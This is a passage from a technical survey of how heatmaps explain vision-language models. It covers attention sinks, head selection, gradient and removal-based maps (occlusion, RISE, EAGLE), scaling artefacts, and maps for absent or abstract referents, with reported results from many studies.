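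Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to see what these long vectors contained. The classifiers recovered the patch's position from 23% of the long vectors and 42% of the ordinary ones. But they identified the aircraft model in a photograph 79% of the time from a single long vector, and 17% of the time from an ordinary one. The encoder apparently reuses patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image. In a heatmap, attention to that information still appears over the patch of sky or wall where the token began.

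They trained the encoder with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch, and this removed the long vectors from the image tokens. In a test of finding objects without labels, DINOv2's score on one set of photographs rose from 35 to 55, while OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 39 to 37. Cleaner maps from a CLIP-type model therefore don't guarantee better localisation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the few neurons that produce the long vectors.

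In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B inherits only some of its sinks from the image encoder. The encoder's long vectors attracted 1.13% of the language model's attention per token, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. The language model's own sinks attracted 1.27%, but their extreme values were at other positions, so the two are separate groups. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports instead that the language model largely disregards the encoder's long vectors. Zhang, Martin and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of where the strongest sinks originate. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but use different language models, and sinks take 2% of the image attention in one and 24% in the other.

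The tokens to which the encoder gives long vectors are sometimes useful. When Luo and colleagues gave the language model only these tokens, it did well on questions about simple scenes as a whole, but leaving them out improved its answers about details in complex images. In line with this, Schaumlöffel and colleagues overwrote the tokens with the longest vectors and found almost no effect on naming objects (58.1% before, 59.5% after) or drawing boxes around them (35.3% before, 35.1% after). A map that highlights such a token may therefore be faithful for a question about the whole scene, such as "Is this an office?", but misleading for one about a detail, such as "What colour is the key?"

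### Sinks are not salient

Neither kind of token fits the usual description of salience bias. Kang and colleagues compared the locations of LLaVA's sinks with outlines of labelled objects. In the Pascal VOC photographs, 90.5% of the sinks were on background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. For COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. The sinks were modestly more likely than image tokens overall to fall on background, and showed no tendency to fall on conspicuous objects.

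Sinks can therefore explain why a map for "key" highlights the wall. They don't explain a map with heat spread across the red mug, unless a sink happens to fall there. Blurring can blend a sink at the mug's edge into its outline, so the unsmoothed patches are worth checking first. A few isolated hot squares suggest sinks, while a hot area shaped like an object suggests another cause.

Asking unrelated questions about the same picture is another easy check, but it doesn't separate the two causes. A sink receives high attention whatever the question, and a conspicuous mug may too. The size of $\phi$ or the direction of the key vector can distinguish them, but measuring either requires access to the model's internals.

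Some corrections deliberately remove sinks and constant attention to the mug together, without distinguishing them. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) takes the attention map for the question, subtracts the map for a general request to describe the image, and measures how much of the positive remainder lies on the relevant region. This can remove too much. A description of the desk would mention the mug, so when the question is about the mug, the subtraction cancels some of the attention the map should show.

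### Choosing the heads that follow the text

Averaging over all heads mixes a few informative maps with hundreds of uninformative ones. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads useful for locating objects. They ran each model on 1,000 phrases with matching photographs, read the attention of the last text token each time, and applied two criteria.

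The first keeps heads that give enough of their attention to the image, at least 24% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The second prefers maps with one compact hot area. It marks every patch above the map's average, groups the marked patches that touch, and computes the spatial entropy from the share $P_n$ of marked patches in each group:

$$H=-\sum_n P_n\log P_n$$

Four marked patches in one clump give an entropy of $H=0$, and four scattered ones give $H=\log 4\approx 1.39$. The localisation heads are those that most often ranked among the ten lowest-entropy heads for a phrase.

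Adding up the attention maps of only three heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B and drawing a box around the high-attention area gave an acceptable box for 87.2% of the phrases in RefCOCO, a standard test. Shikra-13B, a VLM trained specifically to produce boxes, reached 87.8%. Choosing heads by the image-attention criterion alone gave 23.9%, and choosing them by entropy alone gave 31.3%.

Neither criterion measures whether the map depends on the text. A head with all its image attention on one sink would also have an entropy of zero. Choosing the best-scoring heads separately for each picture lowered the result from 87.2% to 67.4%, which suggests that compact maps of the wrong region are common. Choosing the heads in advance, using pictures where the right region is known, is safer.

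Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, selected heads by whether their attention moves. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels, asked about each panel in turn, and scored a head by its average attention to the panel in question:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{kk}$$

$A_{kk}$ is the attention to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. A head that always attends to the same patch scores poorly because it can attend to the correct panel for only one of the six. The 100 best of the 1,152 heads were concentrated in layers 20 to 28.

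The experimenters then forced these 100 heads to attend to one panel and asked the model what happens in the comic. The answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Forcing 100 other heads had no such effect. On COCO photographs, they steered the heads to an object's box, and the answer named the object in 80% of cases for large objects and 62% for small ones. When they steered other heads, the figures were 37% and 19%. These results show that the heads can determine what the model describes, and they are much stronger evidence of this than an attention map that looks right. But the heads' ordinary attention may not show everything the answer depends on.

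Surprisingly, the top ten gaze heads and the top ten localisation heads barely overlapped. Steering also worked poorly in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where it peaked at 39%, although Kang and colleagues had obtained excellent boxes from the same model. Gandikota and Bau suspect that gaze heads need an image encoder trained together with the language model, which LLaVA lacks. Low resolution may also contribute, because LLaVA-1.5 fits every image into a grid of 24 by 24 tokens, which leaves each panel of a long strip only about four tokens wide.

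A later study, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), traced a multi-step task and found that the published gaze heads are used only in the step that reads from the image. Other heads link a position to its content or pass the result on. Of 18 heads involved in that linking, only 3 were among the top 100 gaze heads, close to the number expected by chance. A map from gaze heads could therefore correctly show where the model read but miss a mistake made afterwards.

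### Gradients and Reverse Contrast Attention

Weighting attention by its gradient deals with sinks without having to find them. Since $o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$, the effect of one attention weight on the output score $S$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j$$

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, the gradient is too, so the sink gets a low score. This fits *AnswerMap*'s deletion test, where gradient-weighted attention did about twice as well as raw attention. Gradient weighting would lower sink scores less in Gemma-4, whose sinks have value vectors of ordinary size.

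*Interpretable Open-Vocabulary Referring Object Detection with Reverse Contrast Attention* (Juanico, Atienza and Go, 2025) describes a less selective method. It reduces the extreme attention values in the final layer and raises the middling ones, on the theory that relevant tokens are often present but get too little attention. This would help in the desk example, because the key patches get less attention than the wall patch but more than the background. It could just as easily raise other middling patches that are irrelevant to the question.

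The models' boxes improved in 11 of 15 cases, by up to 26.6%, on FitAP, a variant of average precision. Average precision requires ranking the boxes by confidence, which these models don't report, so Juanico and colleagues rank them by the box's area times its overlap with the correct box. This ranking uses the right answer and puts larger boxes first among equally accurate ones. The gains are evidence that changing the attention can change the boxes, but weak evidence that it helps with small objects.

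### Does attention miss what the question needs?

Even with the sinks excluded, the relevant region may get too little attention. In *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026), the region the question was about accounted for 13.1% of the attention links between image patches when the answer was right and only 4.2% when it was wrong. The paper attributes the errors to misplaced attention. Object size could explain part of this gap, because a small object covers fewer patches and is also harder to recognise.

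*R³Sieve* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In most of the wrong answers, the last prompt token's attention covered each of the question's outlined targets in at least one of the language model's 36 layers. Requiring the attention to cover all the targets in the same layer removed only one such case per model. The test is lenient because each target has 36 chances to be covered, but the result agrees with what *MLLMs Know Where to Look* found for misread text. Insufficient attention probably explains only some of the errors.

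## Questions about abstract, relational or absent things

The key on the desk has an outline, so anyone can check whether a heatmap highlights it. Many ordinary questions to a VLM don't name an object that can be outlined in the image. For questions such as "Which of these is smaller?", "Is the desk tidy?" and "Is there an elephant in the picture?", it is less obvious which parts of the image the heatmap should highlight.

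### What a correct map would mark

Attribute words such as "red" or "metal" are the easiest because they have a correct map, one that marks everything with the property. On the desk, the map for "metal" should mark the key and any paper clips.

When a question involves a comparison or relation, the evidence for the answer includes more than the referent. "The smaller object" refers to the key, but identifying it requires comparing the key with the mug. A map that only has to locate the referent should mark just the key, while a faithful map of a model that made the comparison should mark both objects. In the second case, heat on the mug is correct, although it is usually a symptom of salience bias.

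Scene-level and abstract words may have many correct maps. A model could judge the weather from the sky, wet pavement, umbrellas or the sharpness of the shadows, and two models that used different clues should get different maps. Localisation isn't well defined for these words because there is no single region to find, but an experimenter can still test faithfulness by hiding the sky, for example, and seeing whether the answer changes.

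Suppose a model is shown a photo of a desk and asked whether it contains an elephant. A map of the elephant's location should be blank, but it is less clear what a map of the reasons for answering "no" should show. Hiding any one patch of the photo would not change the answer, so no single patch is necessary, yet the model needs the whole picture to rule out an elephant.

The map could also mark places worth searching. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two VLMs to point to every place they would examine before deciding whether an object was present. In 2,413 scenes without the object, the places Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking chose had an average correlation of 0.45 with where people looked when searching for the same object, but only 0.19 with where people looked when memorising the scene. Heat on a table could therefore be a sensible response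 to "bottle" even if there is no bottle. However, these points came from the model's written answers. Maps that Zhang made from attention weights matched human gaze less well, though they changed with the task in the same way.

### How Grad-ECLIP makes a map for a word

The most detailed tests of attribute words use Grad-ECLIP, from Zhao and colleagues. The method starts from the vector $o$ that the class token takes in through attention in the last layer, and approximates the match score $S$ as a weighted sum of that vector's channels:

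$$S\approx\sum_c w_c\,o_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c},\qquad o=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the class token's attention to patch $i$ and $v_i$ is the patch's value vector, so patch $i$ contributes $a_i\sum_c w_c v_{i,c}$. The attention weights are so concentrated that a map of these contributions would show only a few isolated spots. The method therefore replaces $a_i$ with a softened weight $\lambda_i$, the raw query-key product rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sets negative results to zero. It also runs the layer with one attention head instead of twelve, which removes some of the highlighting around the object. Both changes make the map cleaner, but the map then describes a slightly different computation from the one that produced the score.

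A patch's score depends on the text only through $w$, which is linear in the text vector. So if the vector for "red key" is roughly the sum of the vectors for "red" and "key", the map for "red key" will be roughly the sum of the two maps.

### Colour, shape, material, size and position

Zhao and colleagues took 50 random images from CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders. They outlined the objects with a segmentation model, checked the outlines by hand, and made Grad-ECLIP maps for prompts such as "red object", "rubber object" and "left object". The table gives the average agreement between each map and the correct outlines.

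| Measure | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Correlation | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

Results are best for colour, somewhat worse for shape and material, and poor for comparative size and position. Position also ranks last on three other measures in the same test.

The ranking of the scores is more trustworthy than their exact values. A flat map has a cosine similarity equal to the square root of the share of the image that the target covers, so it would score 0.28 for a target covering 8% of the image, the same as the score for position. This baseline is lower for small objects than for large ones, so part of the deficit for size may be due to area. The correlations are also hard to reconcile with the cosines. An ordinary correlation of 0.04 would fit a cosine of 0.67 only if the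 objects of one colour filled about 40% of the picture, which CLEVR objects don't, so the paper probably computed the two on different scales.

In a further test, adding "left" to "sphere" did not change how well the maps agreed with the correct object. Zhao and colleagues conclude that position words do not influence CLIP's matching. This is likely, but the evidence comes from the maps, and a more direct check would be to mirror the picture and see whether the score for "left sphere" changes.

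They also used 60 COCO photographs to test how the maps for single words combine. The map for a matching adjective and noun, such as "young horse", had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the sum of the two words' maps and 0.79 with their product. Taking the larger of the two words' scores at each patch gave a similarity of 0.96, almost as high as the sum. The experiment therefore counts against multiplication but doesn't show exactly how the words combine.

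Multiplying the maps would be closer to what the phrase means than adding them. A young horse is both young and a horse, and a product is high only where both maps are high, while a sum can be high where only one is. On the desk, a summed map for "red key" would highlight both the red mug and the grey key, and a viewer could easily mistake the heat on the mug for salience bias when it came from the word "red".

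The additive pattern also hides mistakes in the question. For "white horse" in a photograph of horses that weren't white, the map still highlighted the horses, and match scores for mismatched phrases generally stayed close to the score for the noun alone. The map for "white" alone highlighted nothing, which is correct for an absent attribute, but this is a single example.

### Weather, danger and other properties of a scene

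Qi, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance*, show a scene-level question that worked. Their method, GIFT, reads the question word by word and records where attention to the image rises. For question token $i$ and image token $j$, it keeps

$$\Delta A_{ij}=\max(A_{ij}-A_{i-1,j},\,0)$$

It averages these increases over the nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers in the question, using only one chosen layer and the half of that layer's attention heads with the largest increases. Visual sink tokens mostly cancel because they get high attention at every word. In the earlier example with a sink on the wall, attention to the wall patch falls from 43% to 35% at the word "key", which counts as zero, while attention to each key patch rises from 0.3% to 4.8%, which counts as 4.5 points.

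The experimenters first checked the method on objects. They asked LLaVA-type and Qwen models a range of questions. For the localisation test, they used 1,000 COCO images and asked "Is there a … in the image?", naming an object that was there. The score was the share of the map inside the object's box divided by the box's share of the image, so a flat map would score 1. The increases scored 11.92 and ordinary attention scored 5.40.

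For "What is the weather like in the image?", the GIFT map marked the sky and the background instead of any foreground object. This is only one picture, and since sky is usually large and bright, a map with a strong salience bias might have marked it too. Asking about a small object in the same photograph, or hiding the sky, would help show whether the map reflects the question or just visual salience.

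Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the map may mark irrelevant regions if the question has little to do with the image or the answer doesn't depend on it. They plan to skip the map when no word in the question relates to the image, which seems wise.

There seem to be no published measurements of how well VLM heatmaps handle abstract words such as "danger", only examples. The nearest evidence concerns the text. Zhao and colleagues used the text version of Grad-ECLIP to score how much each word in a caption contributed to its match with the image. Over the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions, human ratings of concreteness explained 32% of the variation in a word's importance, while its frequency had no obvious effect. Much of this may reflect the difference between nouns and words like "of", and captions rarely mention danger. Still, if an abstract word contributes little to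 the match score, a heatmap for the whole caption will mostly show what the concrete nouns refer to.

*Grounded Concreteness* (2026) reports that attention is more diffuse for abstract words than for concrete ones in generative VLMs. The correlation is weak, at −0.10 for the larger models, and it concerns attention among text tokens, so it can't be used to infer which parts of an image a heatmap would highlight.

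### Trends and differences in charts

Charts are useful for studying abstract referents because the correct answer is usually clear even when no object corresponds to it. Given a line chart of monthly sales and the question "Did sales rise over the year?", a model could base its answer on the first and last points, the whole line, or just a title that suggests growth. Answering a question about the difference between two bars requires both bars and probably the axis.

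Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, make a separate map for each token of the answer. They combine the token's attention to the image over all heads and layers of the language model, then place the result on the image encoder's patch grid. This needs no gradients, so it is fast. They check the maps with a deletion metric, which suits a trend much better than comparing the maps with an outline, because the experimenter doesn't have to decide in advance where the trend is. They report that the results support the maps' faithfulness.

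However, combining all heads and layers is risky because many of them attend to sinks or to the same places for every question. A chart's blank margin could appear hot on the map, like the wall behind the desk. Maps can score well overall on a deletion test and still contain such hot spots.

*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) instead weights attention by its positive gradients and sums the layers, using questions from Mini-VLAT, a short test of chart reading. The experimenters chose to add the layers rather than multiply them because adding captured "more interesting artifacts". They judged this by eye, which is hard to avoid when there is no outline to compare with. The visible pattern also depends on how the maps are displayed. The experimenters normalised each map and drew it in rainbow colours, which they acknowledge are controversial but describe as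 the norm.

### How an absent elephant gets a hot spot

Much heatmap software stretches every map before drawing it. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score $s_{\min}$ and divides by the range:

$$m_i=\frac{s_i-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

Every map therefore has a patch in the hottest colour, however low its scores are. Suppose the patch-text similarity map for "elephant" has scores between 0.101 and 0.104 on the desk photograph, which contains no elephant. Rescaling turns 0.1025 into 0.5 and 0.104 into 1, so a difference of 0.003 fills the whole range from blue to red, and the map gets a hot spot as bright as any other. If the part of the score that all prompts share determines the top patch, the hot spot may well be on the mug.

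The problem becomes visible when the maps share a colour scale. The table gives invented scores for three words, and all three maps use the same scale, from 0.10 to 0.30.

| Word | Lowest score | Highest score | Hottest patch, own scale | Hottest patch, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.100 | 0.300 | 1 | 1 |
| Key | 0.100 | 0.220 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Elephant | 0.101 | 0.104 | 1 | 0.02 |

On the shared scale, the elephant map is almost uniformly blue. Printing the unscaled maximum beside each map would also show that the match is weak, provided the reader knows how high a real match scores. That score can differ between words, because some words have fairly high similarity to almost any picture. The safest reference is therefore the same word's scores on pictures known to contain the thing and on pictures known to lack it.

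*Visual-TCAV* (2024) measures how much this helps in an image classifier, not a VLM. The experimenters trained the classifier on pictures with small printed tags and made maps of where it detected each tag. One version scaled each map by its own minimum and maximum. The other used fixed bounds for each tag, which they estimated from example images of the tag and from random images. They tested both versions on 200 pictures with the tag and 200 without.

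On pictures without the tag, the average heat was 0.44 for one tag and 0.27 for another when each map had its own scale, but only 0.003 and 0.001 with fixed bounds. The two versions did about equally well on pictures that contained the tags, where the overlap with the tag (from 0 to 1) was 0.40 and 0.41 with each map's own scale and 0.43 and 0.45 with fixed bounds. A benchmark in which the object is always present, such as *PCLM*'s test of small targets, would therefore hardly reveal the fault.

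Min-max scaling can also hide an object that is present. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) points out that one extreme score compresses all the others, so a single sink can make the key hard to distinguish from the desk. Qi and colleagues clip extreme values at three standard deviations, which limits the effect of outliers, but their map still reaches 1 somewhere for any question, even one about an absent elephant. GIFT then uses the map to strengthen the model's attention to that place.

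### Telling present objects from absent ones

Removing the scaling helps only if the raw scores differ between present and absent objects, and raw attention scores apparently don't. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and sorted the objects it mentioned into real and invented ones. In layers 20 to 27, where object words drew most on the image, image attention was about the same for both groups. In the examples, attention settled on a particular region for both real and invented objects.

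The content of the attended patches did differ between real and invented objects. The experimenters decoded the patches with the logit lens, which applies the language model's output matrix to a token's hidden state to find the word it most resembles. High-attention patches for a real suitcase gave fragments such as "suit" and "lug", while those for an invented phone gave nothing related to phones.

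Wang and colleagues then masked the attended patches and had the model describe the image again. About two thirds of the invented objects disappeared. These tended to come from ambiguous regions, such as a blurry dark rectangle described as a phone, so the heatmap correctly showed what had misled the model. The remaining third persisted, and attention moved to another region. A typical example is an invented microwave in a kitchen. The model mentions it because kitchens usually have one, so the highlighted region explains little about the error.

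These are all objects that the model wrongly reported. There is little evidence from heatmaps on questions that it correctly answers with "no". *H-POPE* (2024) presents relevance maps for yes-or-no questions about objects and their attributes, but only for selected examples.

A reported maximum is more promising if the score measures recognition instead of attention. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied the logit lens to every image token $i$ in every layer $l$ and kept the highest probability of the object's name $o$:

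$$c_o=\max_{l,\,i}\;p_{l,i}(o)$$

Across 5,000 COCO images and 80 kinds of object, $c_o$ was generally higher for objects in the picture than for absent ones, both in LLaVA-1.5 and in InstructBLIP, another early generative VLM. *MAP* (2025) finds a similar pattern in 3,000 images, with high confidence in at least one region for present objects and very low confidence in most regions for absent ones.

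The maximum can still be wrong. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a photograph of a skateboarder with no bench, in which a trained classifier found a high probability of "bench" in some of LLaVA's image tokens. LLaVA then mentioned a bench. A shared scale would also have shown that hot spot, correctly, because the error was already in the model. Such errors may be common for missing parts. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed expected parts from familiar objects and found that ten VLMs tended to report the parts as present.

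Another approach is to train a map that can be blank. *PROVE* (Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to a frozen CLIP model. For each patch, the network outputs two numbers, $\alpha_i$ for evidence that the patch belongs to the referent and $\beta_i$ for evidence that it doesn't, both starting at 1. The map shows $\mu_i=\alpha_i/(\alpha_i+\beta_i)$, and a second map shows the lack of evidence, $u_i=2/(\alpha_i+\beta_i)$.

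A patch of the key might have $\alpha=19$ and $\beta=1$, which gives $\mu=0.95$ and $u=0.1$. A patch of wall would have the reverse, with $\mu=0.05$ and the same $u$. For an absent elephant, training pushes every patch towards $\alpha=\beta=1$, where $\mu=0.5$ and $u=1$. The network isn't trained to mark the whole desk as confident background, because confident background also surrounds every object that is present and so can't indicate absence. The absence score depends on the largest $\alpha_i+\beta_i$ in the image, and Nautiyal and colleagues report that it detects absent referents. Since the added network learns from outlined objects, its map is better evidence about what is in the picture than about how CLIP reached its score.

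Systems that draw boxes have the same trouble with absent objects. *VIRO* (2026) compares how often such systems correctly return nothing when the described target is missing. On the three parts of the gRefCOCO test, GroundingDINO-T, a widely used detector that takes text prompts, did so in 2% to 23% of cases, while VIRO's method did so in 50% to 57%.

Newer generative VLMs may be better at handling absent targets. In a small test in *Beyond Answering* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B returned no box for any of the 13 absent targets, but it also returned none for 11 of the 37 present targets. AURA 2.0, a video model built on it, returned boxes for all 37 present targets, but also for two of the absent ones.

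The form of the question complicates any such comparison. *Tinted Frames* (2026) finds that attention inside the target's bounding box drops from 19% for open-ended questions to about 12% for yes-or-no questions. People usually ask yes-or-no questions about presence, so a faint attention map for "Is there a key?" may reflect the wording even when the key is clearly visible.

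## Maps made by hiding or isolating parts of the image

Removal-based maps use only the model's output, which avoids most of the problems with gradients and attention. For example, a patch that acts as an attention sink shows up as a hot spot only if hiding it changes the output. But the scores depend heavily on how much of the image is hidden at a time and what replaces it.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph, ran an image classifier at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class. The score of a region $p$ is the drop in output when the square covers it:

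$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ filled in})$$

For a VLM, $f$ can be the probability of the answer or the image-text match score.

In one photograph, covering a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the classifier switched to "tennis ball" because a ball was still visible. In another, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A map of that feature's activity would have highlighted the lettering.

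Occlusion takes one run for each position of the square, plus one for the intact image, so an 8 by 8 grid takes 65 runs. Overlapping squares give a smoother map but take more runs. For example, a 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has 21 × 21 = 441 positions.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts of the image at once. Their algorithm has four steps:

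1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and keep each cell with a probability of one half.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with soft edges between cells, and shift it by a random number of pixels.
3. Multiply the image by this mask, which darkens the hidden parts to black, and record the output.
4. Repeat with $N$ masks and average the masks, weighting each by its output.

In symbols, the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

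$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $I \odot M_i$ is the image under mask $i$ and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average mask value. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that, apart from the soft edges, the score is simply the average output over all the masks that keep the pixel.

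An irrelevant pixel therefore doesn't score zero. Suppose the probability of "grey" is 0.8 when the key is visible and 0.2 when it's hidden, the key fits in one cell, and nothing else affects the probability. The key's cell scores 0.8 and the other 48 cells each score 0.5, so the key has only 3% of the map's attribution mass. Subtracting the average output before computing shares solves this.

The scores are also noisy. In this example, an irrelevant cell's score has a standard error of about 0.07 with 100 masks and 0.01 with 4,000. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) explains that an irrelevant cell gets some of the credit when it happens to be visible together with a relevant one, and that this effect fades only as the number of masks grows. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that RISE was sometimes noisy, especially when objects in the image differed in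 size, as they do on the desk.

RISE's extra runs improve the map. When pixels were deleted from ImageNet photographs in the order RISE ranked them, the area under the falling curve of ResNet-50's class probability was 0.108, compared with 0.142 for the 441-position sliding square (lower is better). To explain a caption, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced the class probability with the probability of the next word given the words so far, producing separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". The same substitution works for a generative VLM.

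### The object's size and the square's size

Suppose hiding the whole key lowers the probability of the answer by 0.05 and hiding the whole mug lowers it by 0.15. The mug's total effect is three times as large. But the key covers 4 patches and the mug covers 49, so the drop per patch is 0.0125 for the key and 0.0031 for the mug, which makes the key's effect per patch about four times as large.

Both comparisons are correct. The total shows which object would change the model's output more if it were hidden, and the figure per patch shows where the evidence is most concentrated. An ordinary occlusion map shows neither exactly, because it is made by hiding squares instead of objects.

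Hiding small squares can make a large object look unimportant. If the desk photograph is 224 pixels wide, each square of an 8 by 8 grid is 28 pixels wide. One square can cover up to 77% of the key, which is 32 pixels wide, but only 6% of the mug, which is 112 pixels wide. If the model recognises the mug from the other 94%, every square on the mug scores about zero, even though hiding the whole mug would give a score of 0.15.

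Hiding parts of the image with large squares blurs the location of small objects on the map. A 64-pixel square overlaps a 32-pixel key at positions spanning 96 pixels in each direction, so the highlighted area can be nine times as large as the key. If a mug is nearby, some of those positions also cover part of it.

*SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution maps depend on their settings, showed both errors with a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, hiding squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps. When it was 19 pixels wide, the hot area grew with the square and became larger than the ball. In a separate test, changing the size of a 53-pixel square by one pixel left the maps nearly identical, but the localisation scores varied by about 10% of their average. Small differences between methods on this score therefore mean little unless the methods use squares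 of the same size.

There is no standard size for the squares used to hide parts of the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness, judging by how the maps looked. It is safer to make maps at several sizes and trust only what they have in common.

For vision transformers, the squares should preferably also line up with the patches. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) found that attention to the visible parts of an image fell as the covering pieces became smaller than a patch. The paper proposes that partly covering a patch contaminates that patch's computation. A 7 by 7 grid of 32-pixel squares lines up with CLIP's 16-pixel patches, but most borders in a grid of 28-pixel squares cut through them.

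### Necessity and sufficiency

Occlusion gives a region a score of zero if the rest of the image provides the same evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that occlusion measures a region's contribution to the complete image and ignores all other combinations of regions.

Suppose the desk has two identical grey keys, and seeing either one is enough to answer "What colour is the key?" Hiding one key doesn't change the output, so occlusion scores both at zero, even though the answer came from them. By contrast, the model has to see both objects to answer "Which is smaller, the key or the mug?" The table gives invented probabilities for the two cases. Its last column is the average output with the object shown minus the average with it hidden, over all combinations. RISE detects this difference.

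| Case | Both shown | One shown | Neither shown | Score from hiding one | Score from showing one alone | Score from random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys, either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Key and mug, both required | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

Hiding an object tests whether it is necessary for the model's answer, so this test completely misses an object that is sufficient but not necessary. Showing the object alone tests whether it is sufficient, and completely misses one that is necessary but not sufficient. RISE detects both kinds of object, though less strongly, because it averages over many combinations of hidden and visible regions.

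Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, combine the two tests directly in a method for generative VLMs called EAGLE. It cuts the image into about 64 segments along visible contours and selects them one at a time. For an answer of one token, each step adds the segment that most increases

$$F(S)=p(\text{answer}\mid \text{only } S \text{ shown})+1-p(\text{answer}\mid S \text{ hidden})$$

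where $S$ is the set of segments selected so far. Ranking 64 segments means scoring 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 candidate sets. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, one map for a caption took 436 seconds, compared with 22 for a method of the Grad-CAM type.

The experimenters also ran EAGLE with only one term of the formula. Insertion scores come from adding segments to an empty image in the map's order. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

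| Terms used | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

Each term does well on the test that resembles it, so these results are partly circular. EAGLE's localisation results are more independent evidence because the method never uses object outlines. In maps for single words in captions, its hottest point fell inside the named object's box 78% of the time, versus 67% for the best competing method.

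### What the grey or black fill adds

A black square still carries information, although removal-based methods assume that a filled-in region carries none. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50 began to predict "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". This happened whichever patches they chose, including the least salient ones. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, the classifier's predictions were largely unrelated to what was left.

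The mug covers a quarter of the image and the key only 2%, so damage from the fill adds far more to the mug's score than to the key's. To correct for this, one can hide a piece of bare desk of the same size and similar shape for each object, then subtract the resulting drop in probability from the object's score. Suppose the drop is 0.12 for the mug's shape and 0.01 for the key's. The net effects are then 0.03 for the mug and 0.04 for the key, so the key now ranks above the mug.

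The colour of the fill also biases the map. Covering a grey key with a mid-grey square hardly changes the image, but covering a red mug with the same square changes it a lot. The baseline image in integrated gradients has a similar effect. If the question is about the key's colour, a grey square might even lead the model to the right answer.

Fill artefacts can make different explanations impossible to tell apart. Jain and colleagues made maps of ResNet-50 using eight fill colours with LIME, another method that hides random parts of the image. The top-ranked regions for different colours agreed little more than random choices would. When they tested the maps by blacking out the top-ranked regions, following a random map changed the classifier's answers about as fast as following a real one.

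Vision transformers were much less affected, which is encouraging for VLMs. They also allow a patch to be removed more cleanly, by deleting its token instead of painting over the patch. This caused even less distortion than black squares did. The deletion requires access to the model and has to happen before the tokens exchange information.

But transformers can have this problem too. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An occlusion map of this model would mark healthy tissue as evidence of a tumour.

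Sridhar and colleagues correct this with a single linear layer on top of the model's output scores, trained so that the label for a masked image matches the label for the complete image. This takes little compute and doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it assumes a fixed list of labels. Masking also removes real evidence from some of the training images, so the correction may hide part of the effect that the map is supposed to measure.

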